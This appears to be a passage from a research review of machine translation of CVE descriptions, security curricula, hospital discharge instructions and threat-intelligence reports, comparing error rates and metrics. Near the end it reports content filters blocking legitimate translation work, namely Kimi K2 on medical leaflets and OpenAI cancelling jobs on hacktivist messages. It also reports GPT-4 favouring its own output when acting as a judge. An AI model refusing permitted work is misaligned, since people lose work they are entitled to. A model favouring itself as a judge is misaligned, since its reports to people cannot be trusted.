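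Both versions also contain errors. In the English, the flaw "allows one process to determine" part of the state of other processes' floating-point instructions. One Spanish version has "permite un proceso para determinar", which omits a preposition, so "proceso" reads as a procedure for finding something out instead of the program that does the spying. The other version gets this right but omits "floating point". A machine translation that avoided both errors would lose points for differing from these versions.

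INCIBE may also shorten its texts. Spanish translations are usually longer than their English originals, but the Spanish descriptions in the full database average 303 characters, 15 percent fewer than the English ones. The paper does not explain why. If the translators leave out notes or shorten stock phrases, a complete machine translation will score worse than an incomplete one.

This matters a great deal to anyone who reads the table as a ranking of reliability, but little if the aim is to imitate INCIBE's style, which was a large part of what Román Martínez and colleagues set out to test.

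### Scoring without the reference

The researchers also scored the translations against the English text alone. They represented each word as a vector and averaged the vectors in each description. If *e* is the average for the English text, *s* the average for the Spanish text and *W* a rotation that lines up the two languages' vectors, the score is:

similarity = cos(*We*, *s*)

They did this with three sets of vectors, two trained on INCIBE's texts and one supplied by Meta.

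| Vectors | INCIBE's translations | Dedicated systems | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| INCIBE database | 0.839 | 0.844 | 0.848 |
| INCIBE public corpus | 0.775 | 0.776 | 0.785 |
| Meta | 0.912 | 0.910 | 0.895 |

The machine translations scored higher than the human ones with both sets of INCIBE vectors. This is weak evidence that they were better, because an average of word vectors ignores word order. Swapping the attacker and the victim in a sentence doesn't change its score, and leaving out a "no" removes only one of several dozen vectors from the average.

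With Meta's vectors, the lowest score was 0.78 for both Google and ChatGPT, about the same as INCIBE's 0.77. It was 0.49 for both Bing and DeepL, and 0.41 for Copilot. DeepL had the highest average, but at least one of its translations was apparently far from the source. The paper does not report what went wrong in these cases, and the copying scripts could again be the cause.

### No severity, and possibly familiar text

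Román Martínez and colleagues did not grade translation errors by severity, so their study contains no count of reversed conditions, wrong version numbers or missing warnings. They say that they were assessing translation without a human agent, that manual review would cost too much at INCIBE's volume, and that professional translators had already checked the reference translations. But INCIBE could grade a few hundred translations once, to choose a system, without having to review every translation afterwards.

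Another limitation is that the tests used free versions, which show what an ordinary user could get in early 2025. An organisation can pay for a stronger model, supply a glossary and write a better prompt. The earlier results suggest that a glossary would help with terms, though nobody has tried one on INCIBE's descriptions.

The systems may also have seen the human translations during training. This is an inference, since their developers have not disclosed enough to settle it. INCIBE's translations have been public for years. The machine-readable record of *CVE-2006-0533* hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists the English and Spanish descriptions one after the other, a format well suited to training a translation system. In 2019, INCIBE also deposited a collection of its translations with ELRC, a European programme that gathers texts for the EU's machine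 translation service. If DeepL, Google or OpenAI trained on any of this material, the scores would overstate how well their systems translate new descriptions.

A study of Ancient Greek suggests how large such an effect could be. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), experts assessed three commercial LLMs' translations of the physician Galen and failed any passage with a critical error. The pass rate was 87 percent for a text that already had a published translation and 43 percent for one that had none. But the untranslated text was about drugs and full of rare terms, so exposure to an earlier translation may explain only part of the gap. Researchers could easily test for the effect with CVE descriptions, because new ones appear every day and the test could use only those published after a model's training ended.

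### A NATO curriculum in Croatian

In *Is AI Better at Translating Specialized Language than NMT?* (June 2026), Richter and Vrgoč used Google Translate and GPT-5.4 to translate parts of a NATO cybersecurity curriculum into Croatian from its English and French versions, then had the errors marked by hand. They told GPT-5.4 only to translate the text from one language into the other. Two experienced translators produced the reference translations, and a specialist in military terminology reviewed them.

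One translator, who works from both English and French, then marked the errors in the machine output, and a terminologist checked the result. The English text had 10,655 characters and the French text 12,771, so the table also gives error rates per 1,000 characters of source text.

| | Google, from English | GPT-5.4, from English | Google, from French | GPT-5.4, from French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
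| Wrong terms | 16 | 11 | 23 | 20 |
| Wrong terms per 1,000 characters | 1.50 | 1.03 | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| Other wrong words | 13 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| Omissions | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
| Awkward style | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total without fluency errors | 35 | 23 | 44 | 39 |
| The same per 1,000 characters | 3.28 | 2.16 | 3.45 | 3.05 |
| Fluency errors | 45 | 48 | 52 | 35 |
| All errors | 80 | 71 | 96 | 74 |

For translations from English, the paper gives GPT-5.4's total excluding fluency errors as 30, but its own rows add up to 23. The printed total includes seven phrases that the model copied too literally from English, which the paper classes as fluency errors and leaves out of the other three totals. With the corrected total, GPT-5.4 made 34 percent fewer non-fluency errors than Google, rather than 14 percent fewer.

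At these rates, a 3,000-character advisory translated from English would contain three to five wrong terms. The examples are fairly mild. The evaluator marked "sigurnost informacija" ("security of information") where the official Croatian term for information security is "informacijska sigurnost", and "ciljevi sigurnosti" where the official term for security objectives is "sigurnosni ciljevi". A reader would understand both. The category also includes inconsistent terms, which occurred only in Google's output. Richter and Vrgoč did not grade severity, so it is unclear how many of the 16 and 11 wrong terms, if any, would mislead a reader.

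The omissions were similar, and many were unexplained abbreviations. For example, Croatian keeps the English abbreviation APT for advanced persistent threats (skilled intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time), so the evaluator expected an explanation at first use. In translations from French, omissions were the only meaning-related category in which GPT-5.4 did clearly worse than Google, with 11 compared with 7.

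Richter and Vrgoč set fluency errors aside, reasoning that they would not affect how people use the translation. Many of these errors are semicolons at the ends of list items or the capital letter in "Internet", and setting those aside is reasonable. It is less clearly reasonable for wrong verb forms, because readers of an advisory can learn from a verb's tense whether a patch is already available. Google made ten verb form errors when translating from English, and GPT-5.4 made two.

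GPT-5.4's lead on terms could easily be due to chance. If each of the 27 wrong terms from English had been equally likely to come from either system, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 11 would occur about 44 percent of the time. The evaluation also depends on the judgement of one person, who marked all four translations. That person's general strictness should not favour either system, but the paper does not state whether they knew which system had produced which text.

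Both systems made more term errors when translating from French than from English. Google made 44 percent more from French, but only 20 percent more per character, because the French text is 20 percent longer. The total counts are the fairer comparison if the two texts cover the same content, which the paper does not make clear. Richter and Vrgoč suggest there is less training data for French and Croatian than for English.

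### Where the metrics point the other way

Richter and Vrgoč also ran four metrics, here on a scale of 0 to 100. BERTScore compares the vectors of words in their context.

| | BLEU | TER (lower is better) | BERTScore | COMET | Wrong terms per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, from English | 50.42 | 40.78 | 91.88 | 95.02 | 1.50 |
| GPT-5.4, from English | 40.75 | 48.02 | 91.89 | 95.71 | 1.03 |
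| Google, from French | 26.89 | 62.81 | 87.05 | 92.53 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.4, from French | 31.51 | 57.06 | 89.62 | 94.67 | 1.57 |

In translations from English, Google beat GPT-5.4 by almost ten BLEU points and seven TER points, but it had more wrong terms and nearly twice as many other wrong words. GPT-5.4 scored higher on COMET by less than a point, and on BERTScore by a hundredth of a point. An organisation that chose a system by BLEU would have picked the one with more errors in meaning. GPT-5.4 probably did worse on BLEU and TER because it rephrased more freely.

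The metrics also don't accurately measure how much worse translations from French are than translations from English. Google's BLEU score was 47 percent lower from French than from English, but its rate of wrong terms was 20 percent higher. GPT-5.4's BLEU score was only 23 percent lower, but its rate of wrong terms was 52 percent higher.

Richter and Vrgoč report a high correlation between the metrics and human judgement, but four translations are too few to establish one. In the translations from French, all four metrics and the evaluator preferred GPT-5.4. In those from English, only COMET and, barely, BERTScore agreed with the evaluator.

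This disagreement makes the Spanish ranking less certain, because it is based entirely on such metrics. DeepL and Google scored higher than ChatGPT, but by far smaller margins than Google's BLEU lead in Croatian. An expert who marked the Spanish errors might have ranked ChatGPT first or confirmed the order. The order has some support, since ChatGPT scored slightly lower on both COMET and BLEU. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* found that metrics agreed significantly with experts only on a text where translation quality varied widely. The top three systems in the Spanish study are so close together that metrics are unlikely to separate them reliably.

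Different versions of COMET use different scales, so the two studies' scores, around 0.7 for Spanish and 95 for Croatian, do not show that the Croatian translations were better. Román Martínez and colleagues used a COMET model from 2020.

### Other languages and newer models

Nobody appears to have published a test of security advisories machine-translated into Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or German, although a study published only in Japanese or Korean could easily escape notice. The Spanish and Croatian results are a poor guide to these languages, especially the Asian ones. For example, a Japanese translator often has to choose between spelling an English term phonetically and using a native word, a choice that rarely comes up in Spanish. There also seems to be no test on security text of any model newer than GPT-5.4.

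The closest studies of Arabic translation cover food safety and law rather than security. *Specialized Translation Quality* compared Google Translate, DeepL and ChatGPT on food safety regulations translated from English. It used automatic metrics to select one system, DeepL, then marked the errors in its output by hand. The output contained errors in accuracy and terminology, even though it read almost as well as a human translation. Since only DeepL's output was marked, the study cannot show whether the metrics selected the right system. *Large language models in high-stakes Arabic-to-English legal translation* tested newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek-V3, on 100 terms from Palestinian criminal judgments. Each term was presented in its full original sentence, which would also suit ambiguous security terms such as "key". On security, *Lost in Translation*, by Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues,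 evaluated machine translation of cybercrime forums, where the language is very different from that of an official notice.

Security experts have judged how well LLMs preserve the meaning of CVE descriptions, but only within English. In *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions*, Vehomäki and Kaski (2026) asked LLMs to simplify 40 descriptions, and two groups of experts evaluated the results in two rounds of surveys. The rewritten texts looked simpler, but the models struggled to preserve the meaning. This finding may not apply to translation, which doesn't invite a model to drop detail as simplifying does. The same method would work for translations, and 40 descriptions is a manageable number for bilingual experts to check.

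## Care instructions graded for possible harm

The Spanish and Croatian studies don't show how many of the errors in a translated advisory would hurt anyone. Medical researchers have asked this about their own documents, mostly discharge instructions, which patients take home from hospital to know which medicine to take, what to watch for and when to come back. Like an administrator with an advisory, patients have to carry out the instructions, usually without an expert present.

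Medicine has the strongest evidence on harm because its better studies use real hospital documents and have bilingual graders score each error by its likely effect on the patient. The graders do not know whether a person or a machine produced the translation. They also grade professional translations of the same documents, which lets researchers compare the machine's error rate with a human one. No published study of security text seems to have done all of this.

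### Four languages at a Seattle hospital

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative of these studies. It used 34 discharge instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital issued between May 2023 and May 2024. They ranged from 76 to 1,177 words, with a median of 243. Most were template text, and six were written from scratch for individual patients.

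The machine translations came from Azure AI Translator, Microsoft's neural system. The hospital had also considered an LLM, but its language staff preferred the neural system in a small trial and its informatics leaders feared that an LLM would invent content. The team then trained the system further on the hospital's own translated leaflets (1,917 in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese). In a blinded comparison of two documents per language, only the Vietnamese output improved, so the team used the standard models for Spanish and Chinese. Microsoft did not offer this training for Somali, the fourth language.

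Professional translators translated the same 34 documents. The researchers divided each document into sections of about 30 to 80 words, 148 in all, and recruited two other professional translators per language as graders. Each grader scored about half of the sections. The same person always scored both versions of a document, though not one straight after the other. Severity ran from 1 (worst) to 5, and the researchers counted scores of 1 to 3 as clinically impactful. When a grader could not judge the clinical effect, two pediatricians decided. Their scoring guide has these examples, with the errors put back into English:

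| Score | Likely effect | Original | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harms the patient | Check that the nasogastric tube is in the right place before each feeding | Check that the test tube is in the right place |
| 1 | Harms the patient | I do not feel good and need to take my rescue and controller medicines | I do not feel good |
| 2 | Impairs care | After surgery, expect changes in sensation | Expect changes in poetry |
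| 3 | Delays care | Call the cardiologist about limping | Call about (unintelligible word) |
| 4 | Unclear | Call the doctor about lethargy | Call about excessive sleeping |
| 5 | None | Call the orthopedic resident on call | Call the orthopedic resident |

A nasogastric tube runs through the nose to the stomach, and feeding a child through one that has slipped into the airway can be fatal. A parent who reads "test tube" may not know what to check. But "test tube" at least looks odd. The second example reads perfectly well without the medicines, so nothing prompts the parent to doubt it. The last example is also an omission, and it does no damage at all. The type of an error therefore says little about its severity, and the counts of wrong terms and omissions in the Croatian study can't be converted into a rate of harm. (Martos and colleagues do not specify whether a machine or a person made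 the errors in these examples.)

The table gives the number of sections and documents with at least one clinically impactful error.

| | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Documents, machine | Documents, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 (7%) | 10 (7%) | 8 (24%) | 4 (12%) |
| Vietnamese | 60 (41%) | 20 (14%) | 28 (82%) | 13 (38%) |
| Chinese | 77 (52%) | 29 (20%) | 30 (88%) | 20 (59%) |
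| Somali | 136 (92%) | 19 (13%) | 33 (97%) | 11 (32%) |

In Spanish, the machine and professional translations had the same number of bad sections. In Somali, almost every machine-translated section was wrong in a way that could affect care. Vietnamese and Chinese fell between the two, with bad sections about three times as common in the machine translations as in the professional ones.

The graders for one language may have been stricter than those for the other, so the machine's lower rate of bad sections in Vietnamese (41 percent, against 52 percent in Chinese) does not prove that it translates Vietnamese better. Comparing the machine with professional translators partly corrects for this, because the same graders judged both. The machine had 3.0 times as many bad sections as the professionals in Vietnamese and 2.7 times as many in Chinese, so by this measure it did slightly worse in Vietnamese.

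Martos and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognised machine output from its style, which could have made them harsher. The Spanish results suggest that this bias was small, because Spanish graders gave machine output clearly lower marks for fluency (3.82 against 4.20) but nearly identical marks for severity (4.66 against 4.69).

### Professional translators also make harmful errors

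Graders judged that more than half of the professionally translated Chinese documents contained an error that could at least delay care. For professionally translated Spanish documents, the figure was about one in eight.

These rates probably overstate the harm that patients suffer. The threshold includes errors that would only delay care, a single person graded most sections, and nobody followed real patients to see what they did. The machine's rates have the same limitations, so the comparison between the two is more trustworthy than either figure alone.

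Some "professional" translations may also start as machine drafts. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ordered reference translations from an accredited service for *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, and the service disclosed that its Arabic version was a machine draft revised by a translator. The industry standard allows this. Some errors that graders attribute to professionals could therefore be machine errors that a professional failed to correct, though there is no sign of this in the Seattle study.

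### From a section to a whole document

Patients receive whole documents, so the document rate matters more to them than the section rate. If errors fell independently, the first rate would follow from the second. With *p* as the share of bad sections and *n* as the number of sections per document, the share of documents with at least one bad section would be:

share of documents = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

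*n* is 148 ÷ 34, or about 4.4. In Spanish, *p* is 10 ÷ 148, or about 7 percent, so the formula predicts bad sections in 26 to 27 percent of documents, depending on rounding. The graders found them in 23.5 percent of the machine-translated documents. The next table repeats the calculation for every language, using unrounded counts.

| | Machine, predicted | Machine, observed | Professional, predicted | Professional, observed |
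|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 26% | 24% | 26% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 90% | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| Chinese | 96% | 88% | 61% | 59% |
| Somali | 100% | 97% | 45% | 32% |

The observed share is lower in every case, probably because bad sections cluster in documents with rare terms or tangled sentences. All ten of the professionals' bad Spanish sections were in four documents. If the errors were independent, they would have been spread over about nine.

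Differences in length have a similar effect. The formula treats every document as average in length, but a 76-word document has only one or two sections that could contain an error. Suppose half of the documents had two sections each and the other half shared the remaining 114. The prediction for machine-translated Chinese would then drop from 96 to 88 percent even if errors were fully independent, and 88 percent is what the graders found. The Chinese gap is therefore weak evidence that errors cluster. The gap for professional Spanish translations is better evidence, because the same uneven lengths would lower that prediction only to 25 percent.

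For anyone estimating the risk in a long advisory from an error rate per sentence, the formula therefore gives something close to a ceiling.

The document counts also make the Spanish results less reassuring. Harmful errors appeared in eight documents translated by machine and four translated by professionals. With only 34 documents, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22), but a sample this small could also fail to reveal a real doubling of the risk. Martos and colleagues chose their sample size to compare average section scores, and the Spanish result on that measure is solid.

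### Other hospitals and other systems

In an earlier study, *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations* (Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues, 2019), professional translators checked translations of 100 sets of emergency department instructions. They found errors in 8 percent of the Spanish translations and 19 percent of the Chinese ones. Two percent of the Spanish translations and 8 percent of the Chinese ones were potentially harmful.

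Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, came closer to testing what a reader understands. They translated 20 common instructions into seven languages and asked 20 bilingual volunteers with no work experience in medicine or translation to explain each one in English. The volunteers got the intended meaning 94 percent of the time in Spanish, 90 in Tagalog, 82.5 in Korean, 82 in Chinese, 77.5 in Vietnamese, 67.5 in Farsi and 55 in Armenian. The Armenian and Farsi figures each come from only two people.

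Two of the worst errors involved drug names. An Armenian translation told patients they could take an "anti-tank missile" for pain instead of ibuprofen. In Chinese, the blood thinner Coumadin became soybean, so patients whose Coumadin level was too high would be told to stop taking soybean. The first error is absurd enough for a reader to notice, but the second could leave a patient taking a drug that causes bleeding. Google has since replaced these models, so the percentages are out of date, but a system can still mistake a product name for another word.

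Three more recent studies tested later systems:

- Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (2025), compared ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency department instructions. Both translated at least 90 percent of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond translation*, give the figures as about 89 percent for ChatGPT-4 and 80 percent for Google.
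- Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translated four short instructions with the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. One blinded medical translator per language graded all of the output.
- Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, ran a pilot of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 100 real instructions, with two doctors and two medical interpreters as reviewers.

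The table shows the share of instruction sets that contained a potentially harmful error, with the Seattle results for comparison.

| Study | System | Spanish | Chinese | Vietnamese | Other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martos and colleagues | Azure AI Translator | 24% | 88% | 82% | Somali 97% |
| Kong and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, Google Translate | 6% or less | 6% or less | not tested | Russian 6% or less |
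| Wu and colleagues | ChatGPT-4 | not tested | not tested | 0 of 4 | Albanian 0 of 4, Portuguese 0 of 4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Copilot and Google Translate, each | not tested | not tested | 0 of 4 | Albanian 2 of 4, Portuguese 1 of 4 |
| Carreras Tartak and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 of 100 | not tested | not tested | none |

The harm rate for Chinese ranges from 6 percent or less to 88 percent. The systems are unlikely to differ this much, since Google Translate and Azure AI Translator are both mainstream neural systems. Much of the difference probably comes from what the graders counted as harm, and some from the texts. A harm rate from one study therefore can't be used to predict the rate in another setting. Comparisons within a study, between machine and professional translation or between two languages, can be carried over to another study, but only the Seattle study in the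 table reports harm for both a machine and professionals.

The zero counts are also uncertain. ChatGPT-4 made no harmful errors in 12 translations, but a system that makes one in every five translations would still have about a 7 percent chance of the same result. The paper reports a total of five harmful errors for Copilot and Google Translate together, but its breakdown by language seems to add up to six. The translators often marked a text as harmful because the system had mistranslated an acronym or left it unexplained, a weakness that also appears with security vocabulary.

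The Spanish pilot is large enough to be encouraging. The reviewers flagged one of the 100 translations, because it rendered "concussion" as "conmoción cerebral", and on a second look accepted that as one of several correct terms. If the sample is typical, such reviewers would probably reject fewer than 3 percent of translations. But they saw no professional translations, so we can't tell how strict they were. The Seattle graders found harmful errors in 12 percent of professional Spanish documents. Either Claude was much better than those professionals, or the reviewers were more forgiving than the Seattle graders. The team had also refined its prompt on instructions from the same hospital before the test, which is good practice for a hospital but gives better results than a casual user would get.

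### Where an LLM met a professional baseline

In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o with professional translators on 20 real instructions in six languages. The 42 graders included doctors, nurses, family caregivers and translators, and none knew the source of a translation. The study used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which appears to be the newest model that has been both graded blind for harm and compared with professional translators.

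GPT-4o did about as well as the professionals in Spanish and Bengali and generally worse in Arabic and Chinese. It did worst in Armenian and Somali on every scale, including risk of harm. For overall quality in Armenian, it averaged 2.4 out of 5 and the professionals 3.6. Researchers usually class Bengali with Armenian and Somali as a language with little digital text, yet GPT-4o scored 3.6 in Bengali and the professionals 3.5, so the amount of text online evidently doesn't reliably predict how well a system will do.

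When a professional corrected GPT-4o's output, the Armenian score rose to 3.9, higher than the score for professional translations done from scratch. The corrected versions also scored higher overall in Bengali and Spanish, and about the same in the other three languages. Correcting a draft took an average of 7.1 minutes, compared with 16.8 for translating from scratch. In Armenian, where the draft was poorest, correcting took only slightly less time, at 11.2 minutes compared with 13.0.

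The graders agreed only moderately. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.77 for Armenian but between 0.50 and 0.61 for the other languages. That is enough agreement to make a gap of more than a point convincing, as in Armenian, but not a gap of a tenth of a point.

An earlier study led by Brewster found a similar pattern when it tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on 20 standardized instructions (Gotkine, 2024, *Machine Translations Similar to Professionals for Spanish, Portuguese Discharge Instructions*). Both systems matched professional translations in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole.

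### Newer models

The gap in translation quality between languages may be closing. *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 on 22 public leaflets about vaccines and cancer. Each model translated the leaflets into eight languages, then translated its own output back into English without seeing the original. A program called LaBSE converted both English versions into vectors and measured their similarity, with 1 as a perfect match. Haitian Creole averaged 0.955 and Tagalog 0.950, about the same as Spanish at 0.954.

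This is good evidence that the models convey the gist in all eight languages, but much weaker evidence about harm. Anyaegbuna and colleagues warn that such scores may miss an invented dose or a "do not take" that has become "take". A model that translates back into English can also repair a clumsy sentence by guessing what the writer meant, which a patient may be unable to do. The scores hardly changed when the researchers had other models do the back-translation. That rules out the worry that a model favours its own output, but any capable model could make the same repairs.

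The professional translations show the problem most clearly. They scored 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, while Claude Opus 4.5's own translations scored 0.987. This is probably because a literal translation returns to its original wording more reliably than a free one, not because Claude translated better than the professionals. When the researchers compared the models' output directly with the professional translations, a gap between languages reappeared, with COMET scores averaging 0.879 for the four languages with the most online text and 0.837 for Haitian Creole and Tagalog.

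In late 2026, human graders still rated human translations above an LLM's. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste with little digital text, compared human and LLM translations of 100 documents. On a five-point scale, the human translations averaged 4.53 for medical accuracy and 4.33 for fluency, while the LLM's averaged 4.18 and 3.86. The accuracy gap is far smaller than the gap in meaning for Somali in Seattle, where the machine scored 2.31 and the professionals 4.28, but the comparison is rough because the scales and graders differed. The LLM's 4.18 average could reflect many slight errors or a few dangerous ones.

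The choice of model also matters. In *Large Language Model Translation of BI-RADS Breast Imaging Reports into Arabic* (2026), blinded experts graded translations of five breast-imaging reports by Gemini, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Gemini scored highest and ChatGPT lowest in every category. The paper singles out errors about which breast is affected and about the size and location of a finding, because each can change the diagnosis even when the rest of the sentence is correct. Five reports are too few to rank the models for other work.

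Technical writing may widen the gap again. Li and colleagues used six systems, including GPT-4o, Google Translate and DeepL, to translate a plain summary for a patient and a letter between doctors that was full of jargon and abbreviations. In Chinese, BLEU scores fell from 0.42–0.52 on the summary to 0.24–0.27 on the letter, but in Vietnamese they barely fell. The study used only one document of each kind and no human grading, so these results could reflect the wording of a single reference translation. Still, they are a reason not to assume that results for patient leaflets hold for text that specialists write for each other.

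### What carries over to security text

The gap between languages very likely carries over from care instructions to security advisories. It appears with neural systems and LLMs, in several hospitals and with different kinds of graders, and its usual explanations (less training text and greater distance from English) are not specific to medicine. The Spanish vulnerability descriptions are therefore probably close to the best case. An agency that has tested its advisories only in Spanish knows very little about how they read in Somali or Armenian, and the Bengali result suggests that the order of the languages in between is hard to guess.

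The harm from omissions also carries over from care instructions to security instructions, because it depends on the form of the text. If a translation drops the line about rescue medicine for a patient, or the line about disabling a service for an administrator, the reader is left with fluent instructions that are missing a step.

Human translation errors could distort the results of the security studies. Román Martínez and colleagues treated INCIBE's translations as the correct answers to 7,514 questions. If 1 percent of those translations contained a serious error, about 75 correct machine translations could have lost points. The error rates of medical translators do not apply directly to INCIBE's translators, who work on short, repetitive texts in one field, but the two flawed Spanish versions of CVE-2006-1056 show that their error rate is not zero. In a fair test, graders would mark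 both the human and machine translations without knowing which was which.

Anyaegbuna and colleagues failed to get two of their 704 translations because a content filter blocked Kimi K2, probably over words for anatomy or disease. This failure could be more common with security text, since a description of how an attacker takes over a server seems at least as likely to trigger a filter.

Security text uses different vocabulary from medical text, which could make it harder to translate. Medical terms are mostly old and settled, and hospitals have published leaflets in many languages for decades, while security terms are often newer and less settled. But parts of security text could be easier to translate, because commands, file names and version numbers should stay exactly as they are.

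Readers also differ in how well they can catch errors. An administrator who sees a security mistranslation as odd as "test tube" will often notice that something is wrong, and can look up the CVE number or try the English page. A parent at home with a sick child has fewer ways to check. Expertise helps less with an omission or a wrong version number, because neither looks strange on the page. Much security writing, such as a bank's warning about phishing or a notice that a company has lost its customers' data, is for the general public, whose ability to check a translation is closer to a patient's than to an administrator's.

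US rules require a qualified translator to check machine translations of critical medical text, but many patients get no translation at all. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8 percent of patients who preferred a language other than English received their instructions in that language. Khoong told Kurtzman, a writer at the University of California, San Francisco, about a patient with a neck injury who left the emergency department with a cervical collar and English instructions. The patient came back carrying both and had never put the collar on. Some administrators who cannot read an English security advisory are in a similar position. For them, a translation with errors may be safer than none, as long as it does not reverse or omit the step that protects the system.

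## Threat intelligence and incident reports translated for analysts

Security firms, drug makers and regulators also gather reports in many languages and translate them, usually into English, so that one team can compare them. While a patient reads and follows one set of instructions, an analyst works from totals across thousands of reports. The analyst, or more often a program, labels each report with details such as the type of attack or the drug involved, after which nobody may read a particular sentence again.

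Suppose a drug maker investigates a drug whenever five reports in one month link it to liver failure. Five Japanese doctors send in such reports about the same drug, but one translation names a different drug. The count stops at four, so the company does not investigate. All five English reports read well, so nobody has a reason to check the Japanese originals.

Errors can also raise false alarms. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew, according to the trade outlet Slator's *Machine Translation Mistranslations Database Tracker*. People learned of that error because police acted on it. If Facebook had translated a threat as a greeting, probably nobody would have checked, so the known cases are likely to overrepresent false alarms relative to missed threats.

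### Why analysts built their own system

Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their tools and the weaknesses they exploit. Much of it first appears in forums, chats and social media posts. In *Using Deep Neural Networks to Translate Multi-lingual Threat Intelligence* (2018), Ranade, Mittal and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County described a neural system they built to translate such posts from Russian. They said they did not use public tools because confidentiality policies forbid analysts to enter sensitive intelligence into an outside company's system, and because general systems lacked security vocabulary.

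The team collected English and Russian tweets that contained security keywords and turned the words of each language into vectors. They then matched groups of synonyms across the two languages, had three native Russian speakers check the matches, and trained the network on them. An organisation could run the trained network on its own computers, as it now can with an open-weight LLM.

The system reached a BLEU score of 28.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. Ranade and colleagues also compared it with Google Translate on 1,000 tweets. The two outputs matched for 643 tweets, and two security analysts judged that 349 of the other 357 pairs had similar meanings. The analysts preferred the new system's wording, such as "malware" instead of Google's "malicious programs".

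Agreement with Google is a weak test, since both systems can be wrong, and the standard for "similar" was loose. One pair that the paper presents as similar comes from a tweet about the Ministry of Energy's website, which showed only a red page saying that the site was encrypted. Google named the ministry correctly, but the security system wrote "Council of Defense". An analyst counting attacks by target would have recorded this one under defence instead of energy. Google made the error in another pair, where "Intel processors can be hacked" became "Hacked Intel processors", which turns a possible attack into a past one.

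### When attacker and victim change places

Human translators can't keep up with this material. *Towards Better Understanding of Cybercrime* (Valeros, Širokova and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a translator can handle about 2,000 words a day, while a single hacktivist group (hackers with a political cause) can write more than 1,000 a day. The study covers NoName057(16), a Russian-speaking group that announces its attacks on Telegram.

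A native Russian speaker translated 130 of the group's messages by hand and judged GPT-3.5 the best of the systems tested on the first 100. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on those 100 messages and 25 vocabulary corrections. Seven other native speakers compared the original and fine-tuned models' translations of the remaining 30 messages, without knowing which was which, and chose the fine-tuned model's in 66 of 103 answers. Only about three of the seven finished the survey. Some said the messages upset them, which is another reason to use software for this work.

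Google Translate often altered web addresses. For example, it changed the broadcaster Espreso's address to "Espresso", so an analyst who searched the translations for attacks on that site would have missed the message. Both versions of GPT-3.5 left addresses unchanged.

In one of the paper's examples, NoName057(16) boasts of knocking a news site offline. The original GPT-3.5 wrote that the group had "attached" the site, an error that Valeros and colleagues single out. The next sentence of the translation contains a worse error, saying that NoName057(16) "has been taken down" and making the group the owner of the site. A program that extracted attackers and victims from this text would list the attacker as the victim. Yet BLEU, TER and METEOR all scored this version better than the fine-tuned model's, which identified the attacker correctly.

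Valeros and colleagues also had the problem with content filters that seemed likely from the medical studies. OpenAI cancelled their translation and fine-tuning jobs more than once because its software flagged the messages as hate speech. Unless someone notices that these messages are missing, they are left out of the count, and they may be the ones an analyst most needs to see.

### Forum posts in five languages

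The largest study of this kind, by Mischinger and colleagues, covers cybercrime forums. They translated 400 posts from each of five languages into English with GPT-4, Google Translate, DeepL and Mistral 7B, a small open-weight LLM. For each language, one native speaker with expertise in the field ranked the translations without knowing which system had produced them. The table shows how many times each system came first.

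| | Russian | German | Spanish | Vietnamese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 212 | 172 | 194 | 265 | 201 |
| Google Translate | 86 | 138 | 109 | 113 | 191 |
| DeepL | 63 | 76 | 55 | not tested | 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 39 | 14 | 42 | 22 | 0 |

GPT-4 produced the best translations in every language tested, though only by a small margin in Arabic. It handled abbreviations and spelling mistakes well, but none of the systems handled slang consistently. Mistral, an open model, sometimes cut text, added text or explained a post instead of translating it, so an organisation that needs to keep its data in house should test an open model before relying on it.

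The study ranks the translations but gives no error rate, so it doesn't show how often even the best one was wrong. Automatic scores would have led to a different choice, since BERTScore put Google or DeepL first in all five languages. GPT-4 was also a poor judge. When it ranked the translations of 50 posts, it put its own first 36 times, while the human annotators put GPT-4's first 22 times.

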